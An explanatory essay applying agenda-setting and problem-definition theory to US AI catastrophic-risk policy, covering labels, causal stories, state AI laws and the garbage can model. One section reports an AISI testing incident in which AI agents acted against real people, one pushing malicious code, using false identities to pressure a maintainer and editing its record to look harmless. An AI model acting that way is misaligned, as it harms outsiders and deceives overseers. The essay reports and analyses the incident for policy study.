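# Agenda-setting theory and AI risk policy

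## What AI catastrophic-risk policy asks for, and how issues reach the agenda

Agenda-setting theory is political science research on how governments come to take up some issues and not others, and how the description of an issue shapes their response. Scholars built it on cases such as nuclear power, pesticides, tobacco and poverty. It is useful for thinking about artificial intelligence because AI policy shows a pattern these scholars know well, in which advocates raise the alarm about one problem and governments adopt a remedy for another.

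One example is the US government's AI testing body, which the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration kept it, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, according to R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), turned it more towards promoting innovation. Many of the people who had wanted such a body were worried about the dangers of advanced AI. It is harder to find out whether its tests changed too.

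Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, anticipated this difficulty when there was still little AI policy. They argued that research on AI risk had asked what governments should do but had mostly ignored how a proposal gets through a government. That process can distort a proposal, keep it from fully achieving its aim, or even make it work against that aim.

### The measures

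Catastrophic risk from AI means the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm. Some people who worry about it think mainly of misuse, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen with AI's help. Others think of "misaligned" systems, which pursue goals that their makers never intended. A catastrophic-risk measure is any rule or programme meant to lower the chance of such an outcome. Six kinds come up repeatedly, here in rough order from the mildest to the most drastic:

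- Incident reporting: developers must tell a public authority when something has gone badly wrong, or nearly has.
- Independent testing: someone other than the developer checks a model for dangerous abilities, ideally before release.
- Audits: outsiders check the company rather than the model, for example whether its staff follow its published safety procedures.
- Licensing: a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a powerful model.
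- Power to stop a dangerous model: an official can order a developer to withhold a model, withdraw it or shut it down.
- Limits on development: a cap, pause or ban on some kinds of AI research, or on the computing power behind them.

Licensing and auditing were already being discussed at a US Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023, according to R Street. In November 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat running for majority leader, published a plan that would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen also wanted to ban recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves) where it could let AI agents evade human control.

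People who worry about catastrophe do not agree on this list. Perry and Uuk collected earlier proposals ranging from a complete moratorium on research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad human-level abilities, to a steep American acceleration of "friendly" AGI. Critics reject most of the list. R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued that lawmakers should not treat AI developers as guilty until proven innocent of hypothetical harms, and preferred transparency, best practices and targeted liability. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged senators to regulate AI, but two years later he told them that requiring prior approval would be "disastrous".

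Perry and Uuk also distinguish between governing AI directly to reduce risk and governing it indirectly. In their example, a stronger privacy law would shrink the supply of training data and so slow AI development, even if its text never mentioned AI. A measure can therefore affect catastrophic risk even if its sponsors promoted it for some other reason. A measure's label is the publicly stated problem under which people promote or adopt it, which may differ from the advocates' main reason for wanting it.

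### Why officials attend to few things at once

Labels matter because official attention is scarce. Governments face far more problems than they have the attention and resources to take up, a point the field has held for forty years and Signé (2026) repeats in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*. The usual explanation goes back to Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions with limited time and mental capacity. A person can consciously attend to only one thing at a time. A government can handle somewhat more, as Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, because it assigns thousands of issues to groups of specialists who work in parallel. But Congress and the president take up the most prominent issues only one or a few at a time. The specialists mostly make small adjustments, so a large change usually has to reach the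 agenda of Congress and the president. Even reforms that get that far often fail at the point of decision.

A problem's severity does not determine its place on the policy agenda. Paul Cairney explains in his textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) that no objective indicator ranks problems by how much attention they deserve, so advocates compete to persuade. He also cites Roger Cobb and Charles Elder, who argued in 1972 that an issue spreads most easily if it is new or can be linked to an existing debate, and that the general public gets involved only over very broad goals, which may be far from the original dispute. This is a fair part of the reason someone afraid of an AI catastrophe might talk to voters about children. Perry and Uuk thought few groups would organise around catastrophic risk, because the danger seems remote, abstract and uncertain and the remedies are costly.

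### Terms for how an issue rises

Political scientists distinguish conditions from problems. A condition, meaning any existing state of affairs, becomes a problem when people come to believe that "we should do something" about it, as John Kingdon put it (quoted in Knaggård's *Framing the Problem*, 2013). According to Cairney, poverty became a public issue in the United States in the 1960s because Americans stopped regarding it as a private misfortune, not because it had got worse. Likewise, American developers needed no licence to train an AI model in either 2015 or 2023, but by 2023 some senators had come to see the lack of a licensing requirement as a problem.

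The agenda is the short list of matters that officials are giving serious attention at a given time. Kingdon distinguished it from the decision agenda, the shorter list of matters up for an active decision. In mid-September 2026, AI was on the agenda but not on the decision agenda. NPR reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that some members felt a new urgency after grim warnings from industry leaders, but most were about to leave Washington until after the November election. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted immediate action, while Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, wanted the companies to regulate themselves.

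A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects prominent and leaves others out. Perry and Uuk write that campaigners against autonomous weapons got little press coverage when they warned of "armed quadcopters", but got a lot when they switched to "slaughterbots" and released a short film under that name. The film may have contributed more to the coverage than the word did. A problem definition is broader than a frame, giving an account of what is wrong, what caused it, who is responsible and, by implication, what should be done.

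Political scientists call a widely shared understanding of an issue a policy image. It mixes facts with feelings, and it affects what governments do. Cairney notes that governments that see smoking as a health matter restrict tobacco, while those that see it as an economic matter support the industry. The Senate's image of AI shifted in a similar way. The Judiciary Committee titled its 2023 hearing "Oversight of A.I.", and the Commerce Committee titled its hearing on 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". R Street welcomed the change and is not a neutral source on it, but the two titles are on the public record.

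A venue is an institution with authority over an issue, such as a committee, an agency, a court or a level of government. AI has no settled venue in the United States. House Republican leaders want to bar the states from much AI regulation, but many Democrats and some Republicans oppose this. In the Senate, Van Hollen proposed a joint committee because AI touches every standing committee.

A policy subsystem consists of the officials, interest groups and experts who regularly handle one policy area, mostly out of public view. CAISI's staff, the developers whose models they examine and the outside evaluators who work on the same tests are beginning to form one. Perry and Uuk expected fights over AI safety standards to stay within a circle of regulators, experts and business people, since the public seldom cares about regulatory detail. By 2026 campaign groups were buying advertisements about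 AI, so the wider fight had spread beyond that circle, even if the debate over technical standards had not.

Policy entrepreneurs are the people who push an issue forward. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) defines them as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in pursuit of change, and the term can easily include organisations. Some of the policy entrepreneurs in AI have been wealthy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and advocates have lately turned to the general public. One campaign group, ControlAI, sponsored an episode of the YouTube science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. A central observation of Kingdon's multiple streams framework is that policy entrepreneurs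 often have a proposal ready and look for a prominent problem to attach it to.

### The labels

Advocates and officials have promoted catastrophic-risk measures, or similar ones, under at least six labels: transparency, child protection, national defence, competition with China, data-center costs, and jobs.

Most of them appear in the work of Public First Action, an American non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and stronger oversight. It has ties to separate Republican, Democratic and bipartisan political committees. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported in February 2026 that the group was preparing to ask candidates for their positions on transparency, children, the workforce, national security and whistleblower protection. Its first advertisement, in Tennessee, supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and a bill for a national AI framework.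 By the end of June it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quoted a co-founder, Chris Stewart, on protecting children and defending American workers. The group also speaks openly about AI safety, so campaigning on these other issues need not mean hiding that concern.

The labels can plausibly cover different policies. Transparency suits a legislator who is willing to require disclosure but unwilling to say that the models are dangerous. Child protection has unusually broad support, and NPR identified it as a possible area of common ground in Congress. But it most naturally applies to the chatbots teenagers use, which may not be the models that worry biological weapons specialists. National defence fits government testing fairly well, since a defence ministry has its own reasons for wanting to know what the models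 can do.

Competition with China can be used to argue for or against restrictions on AI. Van Hollen's plan includes stronger export controls, while Johnson rejected any moratorium on AI development because the United States would "lose our edge to China". The data-center label comes closest to an outright limit on development, because large models need large data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building them in the spring of 2026. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) called such a halt a tempting shortcut and argued for democratic oversight instead. Jobs are the hardest of the six to connect with catastrophe, because retraining and workplace protections would do little about a pathogen, although a rule that slowed the spread of AI to protect workers might help.

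### Why advocates choose them

Advocates often care about both immediate and catastrophic risks. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours caution, described "two big buckets" of concern, one for immediate harms such as those to children and the other for existential threats. A single measure can also address both. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, recommends looking for such measures when officials have lost interest in safety. One example is preparing for AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, which a government should want to do whatever it thinks of more extreme risks. Whittlestone adds that the other benefit must be genuine, and that advocates should not "shoehorn in" safety measures under false pretences.

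The tactical case for starting with nearer harms rests on evidence about what moves people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From catastrophic to concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce sustained mobilisation. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives, whereas nearer harms such as lost jobs raise concern. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, compares a protest with a petition. The campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. In the same period, a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center. The comparison is loose, since signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to London and the townspeople had a single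 local project to defeat, but it still gives campaigners a reason to start with data centers. Perry and Uuk suggested in 2019 that work on near-term issues might also earn advocates the contacts and standing they would need later for the larger ones.

Some of the sharpest objections to tactical messaging come from people who want AI development to stop. Leahy and Gabe, who had discussed pauses with safety researchers, investors and politicians, complain that too many of them privately favour a halt, publicly ask for something milder, and call this being "tactical". *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* is a letter from the opposite side, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. It grants that a sincere fear of extinction deserves respect, but attacks organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI.

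Borrowing other groups' arguments also creates a practical problem for AI safety advocates. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that local campaigns against data centers tend to stress water use, a concern that some safety advocates think is greatly exaggerated, while some other opponents of the industry dismiss talk of extinction as the industry's own hype. An advocate who uses the water argument may be repeating a claim she believes is false to allies who don't believe her warnings about extinction.

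### A short chronology

The dates run from the release of ChatGPT to the midterm election. Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in that election.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary hearing, "Oversight of A.I." |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI |
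| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, United Kingdom |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 |
| December 2024 | Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI |
| January 2025 | President Trump's repeal of the Biden order |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce hearing, "Winning the AI Race" |
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI; New York legislature passes the RAISE Act |
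| Spring 2026 | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act |
| September 2026 | Industry leaders' warnings; new calls for regulation in Congress |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win the House and the Senate |

### Content or packaging

A label can change a measure's content or only its presentation. The measure's text and how it works in practice are better evidence of which has happened than its advocates' motives, because outsiders can rarely observe motives and because sincere and tactical advocates may ask for the same bill. The relevant details are which developers the measure covers, what they must do and when, who enforces it, and what the enforcer can order.

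Two laws can both require independent testing but cover different models and different dangers. A law passed in the name of child protection might cover every companion chatbot and have inspectors look for sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. A law written to prevent catastrophe would cover a handful of the most capable models, whether or not children used them, and have inspectors look for help with weapons or attempts to escape control. If a legislature passed only the first, people who had wanted the second would gain little except, perhaps, a corps of trained inspectors. But if the child-protection law let inspectors test the most capable models for catastrophic dangers and block a release on those grounds, the appeal to child protection would have changed how the bill passed but very little about what it did.

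## How defining a problem selects its remedy

In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Most issues contain several possible disputes, each of which divides the public differently. Whoever chooses which dispute people argue about largely decides who will ally with whom and which options will never come to a vote. For example, if senators are asked only to choose between federal and state testing of AI models, they don't vote on whether to ban the models.

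Schattschneider also thought that the outcome of a fight depends on how many bystanders join in. The losing side wants to describe the issue so that more people see a stake in it, while the winning side wants to keep it small and technical. A dispute over how to test a model for dangerous abilities may interest a few hundred specialists, but one over what chatbots tell children interests most parents, who bring their own ideas about what needs fixing.

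### The parts of a problem definition

David Rochefort and Roger Cobb took problem definitions apart in *The Politics of Problem Definition* (1994). Advocates can disagree about any of these elements:

- Cause: who or what brought the problem about.
- Severity: how bad the consequences are.
- Incidence: how many people the problem affects, which groups they belong to, and whether the number is growing.
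- Novelty: whether anyone has seen the problem before.
- Proximity: how close it comes to the listener's own life.
- Crisis: whether it demands action at once.
- Affected population: whether the public regards the people concerned as deserving and familiar, or as strange and threatening.
- Ends and means: whether people want a measure for its results or because it expresses a principle.
- Solution: whether a remedy exists, and whether people find it acceptable and affordable.

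An AI catastrophe rates high on severity and novelty but low on proximity, and nobody can count its victims in advance. Novelty attracts attention, but it also means officials have no tried remedy. Harm to teenagers from chatbots is less severe in total, but it is closer to people's daily lives and the public sympathizes with its victims. An advocate who shifts from catastrophe to teenagers changes several parts of the problem's definition at once, including its cause, which bears most directly on the remedy.

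### Stone's causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that a condition becomes a problem once somebody persuades people that human action caused it and could prevent it.

A story that persuades people what caused a problem also narrows the choice of remedy. Whoever is blamed must stop, behave differently, compensate the victims or face punishment. Those with the skill or power to deal with that kind of cause gain authority. Remedies that don't address the cause begin to look irrelevant, even if they would work. If people blame road deaths on careless drivers, they turn to the police and driving schools. If they blame the design of cars, they turn to engineers and safety regulators, and a campaign for better driving looks like an excuse.

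Stone sorted causal stories by asking whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone wanted the result.

| Story | Purposeful action? | Intended result? | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | No | No | A storm, an earthquake, a machine that runs amok |
| Mechanical cause | No | Yes | A machine or a drilled subordinate carrying out someone else's design |
| Inadvertence | Yes | No | A side effect nobody foresaw, or carelessness |
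| Intent | Yes | Yes | A person or company that knowingly does harm |

*Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook treatment of the scheme, classifies floods and fires as accidents, and companies' choice of profit over pollution control as intentional. Many disputes are about which category an event belongs in. The accused tend to claim it was an accident, or inadvertence if nobody will believe that, while their accusers argue that it was intentional.

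### One incident told four ways

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, ran 122 trials with seven models to compare two simulated networks on which it measures how well AI agents can hack. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, spread over ten of the trials. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and set up false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI halted the trials within about an hour of discovering what had happened, and it has found no resulting harm.

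The event can be defined as a freak accident, since AISI saw a small number of actions under unusual conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. On this definition nobody is to blame, so the sensible response is to prepare for the next accident. Maintainers should check code from strangers, companies should keep up basic security, and testers should warn the people affected, as AISI did through the software platform GitHub. Incident reporting also fits, much as governments keep records of earthquakes, but penalties and licences do not. The definition is weak because people had chosen most of the unusual conditions.

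In a mechanical story, the software does what people built it to do. Stone's category covers things without a will of their own that people have designed, programmed or trained. In AISI's account, the agent acted to complete its task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, and the deception was a by-product of its persistence. The case fits Stone's category imperfectly, because Anthropic presumably wanted an agent that solves hard problems but did not want this attack. The story still places the cause inside the model, so the developer has to train the model differently. Independent testing before release also makes sense on this account, as does licensing or a power to withhold the model, because the model could carry the same tendency into other settings.

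AISI's figures give the mechanical story some support. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In some of those trials, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. However, the trials were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used.

AISI attributes much of the incident to its own oversights. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it did not foresee that they would use it against real people and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some trials it had also misconfigured the task, giving the agent reason to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as the models improved. This explanation makes the tester responsible for both the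 problem and the remedy. AISI is tightening its network controls, adding live monitoring and checking that its tasks are solvable, and it intends to have METR, a non-profit evaluator, review the incident. Someone who accepted only this explanation might want audits of testing bodies, but would have no reason to ask anything of the companies that make the models.

If the problem is defined as bad intent, someone must be to blame, and the model is one of two candidates. When someone challenged its code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. Most people would call that intent in a human being. According to the technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. AISI also cannot say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test,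 and describes its evidence so far as mixed. If the agent did believe that, it did not intend to harm anyone real. If the model is a deliberate adversary, better instructions will not be enough, and the remedies are strict containment, a power to shut such models down and perhaps limits on building stronger ones.

The other possible villain is the industry. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. In that story, the remedy would be an inquiry into the companies' marketing, and rules against dangerous models would seem to help promote them. A story of intent can therefore support either the most drastic measures or hardly any, depending on who the villain is.

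The evidence best supports the mechanical and inadvertent stories, which are compatible because a government could both repair its tests and require developers to change their models. The inadvertent story is easier to act on because AISI can repair the tests itself, whereas a legal duty on developers would need legislation.

AI risk as a whole can also be told as different stories. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity, blames laboratories that do not take the danger seriously and wants an international halt or strict control. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks the real danger is stagnation, blames regulators and wants them to stop interfering. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on harm to marginalised communities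 today and wants those communities to have a say over AI and a right to refuse it. The paper covers only one text from each camp. It shows which policies go naturally with which story, but evidence from legislatures is needed to show whether a change of story changes a law.

### Four state laws

Some of that evidence comes from the American states. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked why Republican and Democratic legislators agreed about AI at first but less so later. They proposed four triggers that can turn a new issue partisan: competing definitions of the problem, the policy tools in a bill, the stakeholders who take part, and the policy subsystem that handles the issue. Advocates can sometimes choose the subsystem, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping.

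A survey sent to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 drew answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties hardly differed on either point, but they did differ on tools, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Support for building up the government's own AI expertise was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans.

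Opinions also depended on how AI was used. 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. For personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, the figures were 53% and 48%. Republicans thought it much more important than Democrats did to listen to private companies, but members of both parties were about equally willing to hear from academics on specific questions.

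The researchers then studied how four laws passed between 2019 and 2022. Idaho's 2019 bill, HB 118, is the clearest example of a new definition producing a different remedy. It concerned algorithms that score defendants to help judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that these tools were free of bias, and its supporters told a House committee that the tools could introduce racial bias. Representative Hartgen denied that the bias existed. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, called the danger theoretical and said that the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness, which the tools might help to replace. Others doubted that anyone could prove a tool free of bias.

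The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, changed his argument, replying that the main problem was that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to each factor. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a trade association, told the committee that transparency was the bill's central purpose, whether or not anyone solved the problem of bias. The bill narrowly passed out of committee, Chaney offered to amend it, and the requirement that tools be free of bias was removed. The final version passed unanimously and opened the documents behind the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

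In Stone's terms, the culprit had changed from bias to secrecy. If the problem is bias, the maker or user of a tool has to show that it treats people fairly, whereas publication is enough to solve secrecy. HB 118 gave defence lawyers in Idaho the right to see how a tool worked, but a tool that openly discriminated would still comply with the law.

The bail industry may have had concerns beyond transparency. Its members lose business when judges release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to make risk assessment harder to use, and Clayton was central to drafting the bill. The stronger version might have served them even better, but they could give it up and still get a law that burdened a competitor.

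Illinois went in the opposite direction. Its 2019 law, HB 2557, required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. The House committee approved it without debate or witnesses, and members of both parties voted for it. Two years later, HB 53 dealt with bias in hiring. Employers who relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person would have to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires to the state. The bill had no means of enforcement, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, described it as dipping a toe in the water. A small bloc of Republicans still voted against it.

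Representative Flowers, a Democrat, had argued that requiring employers to notify applicants might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers an excuse to keep using AI. Her objection applies well beyond Illinois. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that much of the early agreement between the parties was on weak rules like this, which some Democrats accepted as a first step and some Republicans accepted to prevent stronger ones.

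Colorado's 2021 law, SB 169, addressed discrimination in insurance pricing by requiring insurers to test their systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations and several other business witnesses opposed it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The state's 2022 law, SB 113, paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. Racial discrimination was only one of several concerns in that debate. All six academic witnesses supported the bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance law voted for this one.

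The facial recognition law was arguably the tougher of the two, yet it won more Republican votes. That does not fit well with the finding that Republicans prefer softer tools. The definition of the problem may explain the difference, but so may the witnesses, the mix of schools and policing, or the fact that one law restricted public bodies and the other companies. With only four cases and four triggers, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

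Other limits make it hard to apply these results to catastrophic risk. The few legislators who answered a survey about AI may have been unusually interested in it. Jacobson and colleagues examined only bills that passed, so they could not tell whether other bills failed because they defined the problem in an unpopular way. None of the four laws covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They regulate particular uses of software and predate California's laws on frontier developers.

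### Whether advocates can redefine a problem at will

Chaney replaced one definition with another within the life of a single bill, which makes redefinition look easy. Political scientists have collected many similar stories. William Riker's *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) contains a dozen, including one about Senator Warren Magnuson, who wanted to stop a shipment of nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States. Magnuson could not win by arguing that the gas was dangerous, because most senators were glad it was going to another state. He won by arguing that President Nixon had failed to consult the Senate.

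Successful cases alone cannot show how often the manoeuvre fails. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues therefore drew a random sample of the issues that Washington lobbyists were working on. They published the full study as *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues describe it in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* as the largest study of its kind and the only one to use randomly selected issues. The 98 issues ranged from trade with China to a compensation dispute over the difference between a boat and a ship. The team interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials, then went back to one person on each issue 18 to 24 months later to ask whether the arguments had changed.

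In *Washington: The Real No-SpinZone*, Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) found new frames on only four of the 98 issues they studied. On three of them, a new argument was added to the old ones. For example, shops facing online competition began to describe sales tax as a question of fairness between businesses. On the fourth, a new frame replaced the old one. Telephone companies wanted Congress to repeal an old tax on phone bills, but as the economy weakened, legislators came to think mainly about the $5 billion a year that repeal would cost. No lobbyist had planned that change, and it defeated the companies' proposal.

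The interviews suggest why reframing is so rare. Opponents watch for it and rebut it. Lobby groups have hired experts and gathered data to support the old argument, and their allies have agreed to it. Reporters distrust a new argument that suits the person offering it. A lobbyist who changes arguments also risks their reputation, since a congressional aide who has persuaded the boss of one argument will not welcome a different one six months later.

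Government procedure can also keep a problem's definition from changing. *Issue Advocacy and Interest-Group Influence* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2001), an early paper from the same project, describes clinical social workers who had lost Medicare payments for treating people in nursing homes. Congressional staff admitted that the change was probably a drafting error. Budget analysts still counted reversing it as new spending, because residents who went without treatment cost Medicare nothing. The analysts did not count the benefit to the residents. A catastrophic-risk measure could face a similar difficulty, because analysts can estimate the cost of a testing agency far more easily than the cost of a disaster it might prevent.

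A measure can also advance without a new definition. Policy changed to some degree on 30% of the 98 issues within the first two years and on 40% within four, but Berry and colleagues found that reframing was rarely the reason. They give more weight to elections, outside events and years of lobbying. This limits what relabeling can achieve, but it is compatible with Schattschneider's claim, because if frames rarely change once a conflict has begun, the people who set them at the beginning have a lasting advantage.

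The usual reply to the study is that new issues are more malleable. Berry and colleagues leave room for this, because most of the issues they studied were already well advanced and they did not examine how an issue gets its first frame. They also acknowledge that their study period was too short to catch slow changes, such as the American death penalty debate's turn towards wrongful convictions over many years. AI was a new issue for state legislators in 2019. Jacobson and colleagues point out that it had no policy subsystem of its own and that neither party had settled positions on it.

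The Idaho case supports this reply less than it first seems to. Chaney's side argued for both fairness and transparency from the start, then dropped fairness. Under the rules that Berry and colleagues used, that would probably count as a shift of attention between existing arguments rather than a new frame. Yet the shift was enough to remove the bill's most demanding requirement, so advocates and opponents may both be able to change the remedy without a new frame. Jacobson and colleagues also think that the early freedom is shrinking as AI becomes attached to issues on which the parties already disagree and as developers organise their lobbying.

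Some advocates of AI safety have tried to find out in advance which definition would work best. *From catastrophic to concrete* includes a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and to children were the most mobilising and existential risk came last in every demographic group. This result can help campaigners choose what to say first, but it does not show what happens once the industry replies, or whether a legislature that takes up the risk to jobs will go on to write rules for dangerous models.

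### Who defined AI for the Senate

If the first definitions tend to last, it matters who supplies them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony, and the largest group came from the technology industry. Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

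These ideas favour some remedies over others. If AI is inevitable, limiting its development is pointless. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said he did not think it would happen. If American leadership is the aim, rules should be light. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for rules on particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, which would leave little place for licensing powerful models. The promised benefits make present harms seem acceptable, and senators sometimes left out witnesses' caveats about those benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that current systems could not yet help to cure cancer or deal with climate change, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed both among AI's productive uses.

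Leach shows that senators and executives shared these ideas, but is less convincing on where the senators got them. To illustrate inevitability, Leach pairs Nvidia executive William Dally's remark that the genie was out of the bottle with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, before Dally spoke at the third. Large promises also came from outside the industry. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another academic witness, had also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Blumenthal dismissed the idea of a pause at the same hearing where they testified.

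## How ready-made solutions attach to new problems

Several witnesses at those Senate hearings arrived with a remedy to propose. Stone's causal stories start with a cause and end with a remedy. Another line of research, begun in the 1970s, describes the reverse order, in which someone has a remedy and waits for a problem that will make other people want it.

### The garbage can model

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) draws mainly on studies of universities. It calls such organisations "organized anarchies" because their members have no consistent goals, do not fully understand how the organisation gets its results, and take part in its decisions only intermittently. A committee that meets to choose a dean may spend much of its time on pay, parking and a long-running dispute between two departments.

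Cohen and colleagues compare an occasion for a decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. The outcome depends heavily on which cans are available and what people are throwing away. Solutions often exist before the problems they end up solving. In their example, somebody is promoting a computer before the office decides that it has trouble with its payroll.

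They then wrote a simulation that runs for twenty periods, with ten decision makers, twenty problems and ten decisions to make, which they call choices. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods. Together the decision makers supply 5.5 units of energy per period, of which the program counts 60% as useful. This percentage, the "solution coefficient", roughly represents how easily the organisation finds answers. Useful energy totals 66 units over the run. Each problem takes 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units to solve, depending on whether the organisation has a light, moderate or heavy load. Even under a heavy load, the twenty problems need exactly 66 units, so in principle the organisation could always solve everything.

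In each period, the program sends every decision maker to the choice that looks closest to completion, among those open to that person. It assigns problems to choices in the same way. The organisation makes a choice as soon as:

useful energy spent on it so far ≥ energy needed per problem × number of problems now attached to it

Suppose five people with 0.55 units of energy each are working on a choice with three problems attached. Under a moderate load, each problem requires 2.2 units, so the choice needs 3 × 2.2 = 6.6. The group contributes 5 × 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.65 useful units per period and would finish in four periods. But if another choice becomes closer to completion after two periods, the program may move all three problems to it. The first choice then needs no more energy, and the organisation makes it at once without having solved any of the problems.

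A choice can therefore come about in three ways:

- Resolution: the decision makers work on the attached problems until they have solved them.
- Oversight: they make a new choice quickly, while the problems are attached to other choices.
- Flight: the problems move to another choice, and the decision makers then complete the first one without solving them.

Cohen and colleagues varied the load, the spread of energy among the decision makers, and the rules on who could take part and which problems could come up for each choice. Three settings for each of these four factors and four orders of arrival gave 324 runs. On average, the organisation made all but one of its ten choices but left 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved.

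About 40% of choices resolved any problems. The share was 58% when each problem could go to only one choice and 26% when any problem could go to any choice. Important choices were especially unlikely to resolve problems. In organisations with a hierarchy, 86% of the important choices that arrived early were made by flight or oversight, which resolve no problems, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones. When any problem could come up anywhere but each choice had its own decision maker, organisations made almost every decision but solved almost no problems.

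The simulation is weaker evidence about ready-made solutions than its fame suggests. The program contains no particular solutions, and its coefficient of 60% applies equally to every problem. The runs can therefore show an organisation making decisions without solving problems, but not adopting a remedy for the wrong problem. The published code also did not reliably distinguish the three outcomes, so the exact shares are less trustworthy than the general pattern.

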